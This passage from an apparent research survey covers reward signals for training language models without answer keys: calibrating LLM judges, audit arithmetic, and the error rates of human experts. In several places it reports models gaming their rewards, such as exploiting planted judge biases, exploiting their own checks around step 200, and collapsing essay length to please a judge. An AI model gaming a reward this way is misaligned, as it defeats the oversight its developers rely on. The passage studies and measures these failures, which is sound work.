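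It also matters which problems get the labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that the accuracy of majority votes kept falling before training collapsed, and that ignoring the wrong votes kept training stable. With a limited number of labels, they prevented collapse by labelling the problems where the vote would have pushed training furthest from the right direction, whereas labelling random problems did not prevent it. Identifying these problems exactly requires the answers, so the practical version trains small classifiers to predict which problems they are, and it labels 20% of the data. That is far more than ten problems, but these labels also have to repair the training signal.

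### Correcting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of correct responses and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share $q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$ of all responses, and solving for the accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

If the judge accepts 90% of correct responses ($s$), 40% of wrong ones ($\alpha$) and 75% overall, the true accuracy is 70%. A developer has to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$ from responses that people have labelled. The correction divides by $s - \alpha$, which magnifies any error in those estimates, so it is almost useless when the judge accepts correct and wrong responses at nearly the same rate.

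Calibrating a judge often takes more human labels than skipping the judge and auditing the responses directly. Choi and colleagues found that calibration saved labels in only six of 56 combinations of model and judge on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been 80.5% accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right that often. The comparison favours the judge, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on.

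The judge is still useful for training, which needs a verdict on every response, whereas an audit gives only an average. But a correction for the judge's errors that works for one model may fail for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but applying one shared correction to both put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind, because the judge was much better at grading the second model. With separate corrections, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

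A model changes at every training step, so a correction measured at the start may have the same problem later. It is an open question whether a judge can stay calibrated as the model it grades changes.

### A calibrated judge during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured this directly. Their judge has about 27 billion parameters and an output layer trained to choose among options. It reads a mathematics problem and a response, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It never sees the reference answer. The judge answers twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and the method averages the two probabilities. It then adjusts the average $p$ with two fitted numbers:

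$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The fit gave $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which turns a probability of 80% into about 71%. It used 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, although the figure in the abstract is about a hundred labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor then kept $a$ and $b$ fixed and used $r$ as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration error by sorting the model's 25,600 training answers into ten groups by predicted probability, then averaging the gap between the prediction and the share that were right. The judge trained to make decisions had an error of 0.074. An ordinary judge that was built from the same base model and reads probabilities directly from its next-word predictions had an error of 0.141. Both judges used the same labels and the same adjustment, so Agnihotri and Kapoor credit the difference to the first judge's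 training in making decisions. Fitting a new output layer to the base model still gave clearly worse probabilities on three of four benchmarks, so the output layer alone does not explain the advantage.

The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training, so the model did not learn to inflate the reward. Training with the calibrated judge raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. The ordinary judge reached 75.5%, but with one run each, the gap between the two judges is too small to establish a difference.

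The result is encouraging, but the run lasted only 100 steps, and in the experiments with planted judge biases, some models took more than 450 steps to exploit the bias. The judge was about 16 times the size of the model it trained, so the model was not grading itself. The adjustment preserves the order of the probabilities, so it can lower the judge's confidence but can't make the judge prefer a better answer.

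Calibration also failed to carry over to harder problems. In a second experiment, on problems that the model mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Checking 100 random answers would usually reveal a gap that large. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard answers but did not test this in training. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 90% passed the tests, probably because a judge that only reads code misses edge cases that a test would reveal. Recalibrating on 100 code labels lowered the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

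All these measurements depend on answer keys, which were used to make the calibration labels and to grade all 25,600 training answers. Computing the same error for essays would require human judges, who may disagree about what a "correct" essay is.

### A judge for spoken style

Evidence is much weaker without an answer key, as a study of writing style from the same month shows. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's Chinese essays sound less formulaic and more like speech. Before labeling any training data, the judge model had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got them all right. A judge that is right 83% of the time would get a perfect score on this test about one time in twenty.

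The judge compared pairs of essays in both orders, and Qian trained the model with DPO on 89 pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The same judge then preferred the trained model's essays in 18 of 24 new comparisons, with 2 losses and 4 ties. The 24 comparisons came from only eight prompts, so they contain less information than 24 independent ones. They also measure the judge's preferences, and Qian says the judge's agreement with human preferences is unconfirmed.

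Qian found two examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In an earlier experiment, a speech program read essays aloud, and a computer scored how closely their rhythm matched that of human writing. Selecting essays by this score raised the score considerably, but in blind tests people preferred the higher-scoring essay in only 8 of 16 pairs, and the judge preferred it in 9.

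The second was a side effect of the judge's preference for shorter essays. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. When Qian trained on 240 pairs instead of 89, the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Balancing the lengths of the two essays in each pair did not fix this, because a spoken style also tends to be brief. Adding a term that makes the model imitate the chosen essays helped, but the median was still 156 characters in one measurement, compared with 237 before training.

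A human test large enough to answer the question would be affordable. Qian estimates that it takes about 60 pairs to detect a true preference of 70% and about 300 to detect one of 60%. The standard formula gives roughly 50 and 200. The two human tests in the study had 24 and 16 pairs, enough to detect only preferences of about 85% or more.

### Watching for drift

A length check that Qian had planned in advance detected the collapse to 75 characters without any human labels. Developers can track many such properties with very little effort, including length, repetition and the frequency of particular phrases, but these checks detect only the changes that someone thought to measure.

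Finding unexpected changes requires reading the outputs. In experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent search saved outputs for reward hacking. In three successful cases, the agent surveyed the whole run, picked out a suspicious feature, found one point before the change and one after it, and narrowed the interval between them. If each step halves the interval, about ten steps are enough to search a run of 600. Comparing only the first and last outputs can reveal that the model has changed, but it cannot separate the point where a shortcut began from the point where it became obvious. The successful cases mostly involved visible features such as words and templates, and Wang and colleagues expect subtler changes to need human readers or stronger evaluation.

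### Parts that are easier to check

Some outside information requires no labels, because the task contains something easier to check than to produce. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, finding 3 × 7 + 5 takes some search, but checking it takes two operations. A model wrote solutions to 4,000 such puzzles and judged whether each was correct, and its verdicts served as the reward.

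This worked much better than rewarding the model for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks. They then recovered, with reward accuracy staying above 0.5, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It worked with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version worked with only one.

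He et al. argue that such checks stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates an expression, but in this experiment the checker was the model itself, whose weights were changing. A program could also have checked the Countdown answers exactly, so the experiment tests the idea but does not yet show a practical use for it.

Many tasks without an agreed answer contain parts like this. A computer can check whether an essay stays within its word limit, whether a quotation appears in the source, whether a budget adds up, and whether a timetable puts two events at the same hour. A model can also check whether a supplied document supports a factual claim. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses agreement among a model's verdicts as a reward for this kind of task, arguing that agreement is a sign of correctness when the document settles the claim. For the answers about tomato plants,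 a gardening manual could expose the false claim about fertiliser, but not show whether the advice suited the user's garden or was pleasant to read. Training only on the parts that a computer can check would also risk the problem seen with rubrics, where the model met more of the written criteria while its answers got worse in other ways.

### When people cannot judge the answer

The audit arithmetic assumes that the expert is always right. The standard correction for judge models makes the same assumption, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explicitly treats human evaluation as the ground truth. But people often make mistakes, even on factual questions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 quality-controlled annotations of machine-learning papers and found that 26% were wrong.

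*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts catch a judge model's mistakes. The researchers planted errors in its assessments of teaching videos, and the experts caught 44% of them while objecting to 10% of the correct assessments. If auditors of preference labels had the same error rates, they would accept 90% of correct labels and 56% of wrong ones. A set with 80% correct labels would then appear 83% correct, and a set with 60% would appear 76% correct, so a 20-point fall in accuracy would look like 7 points. Checking more pairs would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. Correcting for it with the same formula as for a judge model would take nearly nine times as many labels to reach the same precision, even if the auditors' error rates were known exactly.

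Adding more people helps only if the material contains the evidence they need. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of sessions and tried to tell from the text alone whether an AI system had followed its instructions about how to work. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. By contrast, three PhD-level reviewers in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reached 0.67 on a similar scale when they used a shared rubric to grade 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. This suggests that experts with a clear standard can agree about complex work, though they may also share mistakes.

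Such experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, an audit of 400 medical answers at one hour each would cost $200,000. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that a thorough review of a single transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. Its researchers supervised two AI annotators instead of labelling everything themselves, which again raises the problem of how to check an AI's judgments.

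People do better when an AI system points to a specific mistake and they only have to confirm it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. But the checker found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted in a separate test, and people who review only what it flags will miss the rest.

Planted errors can be used to test the auditors themselves, because whoever planted them knows what they are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An auditor who checks every claim in an answer about tomato plants could also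 miss a common disease that the answer never mentions.
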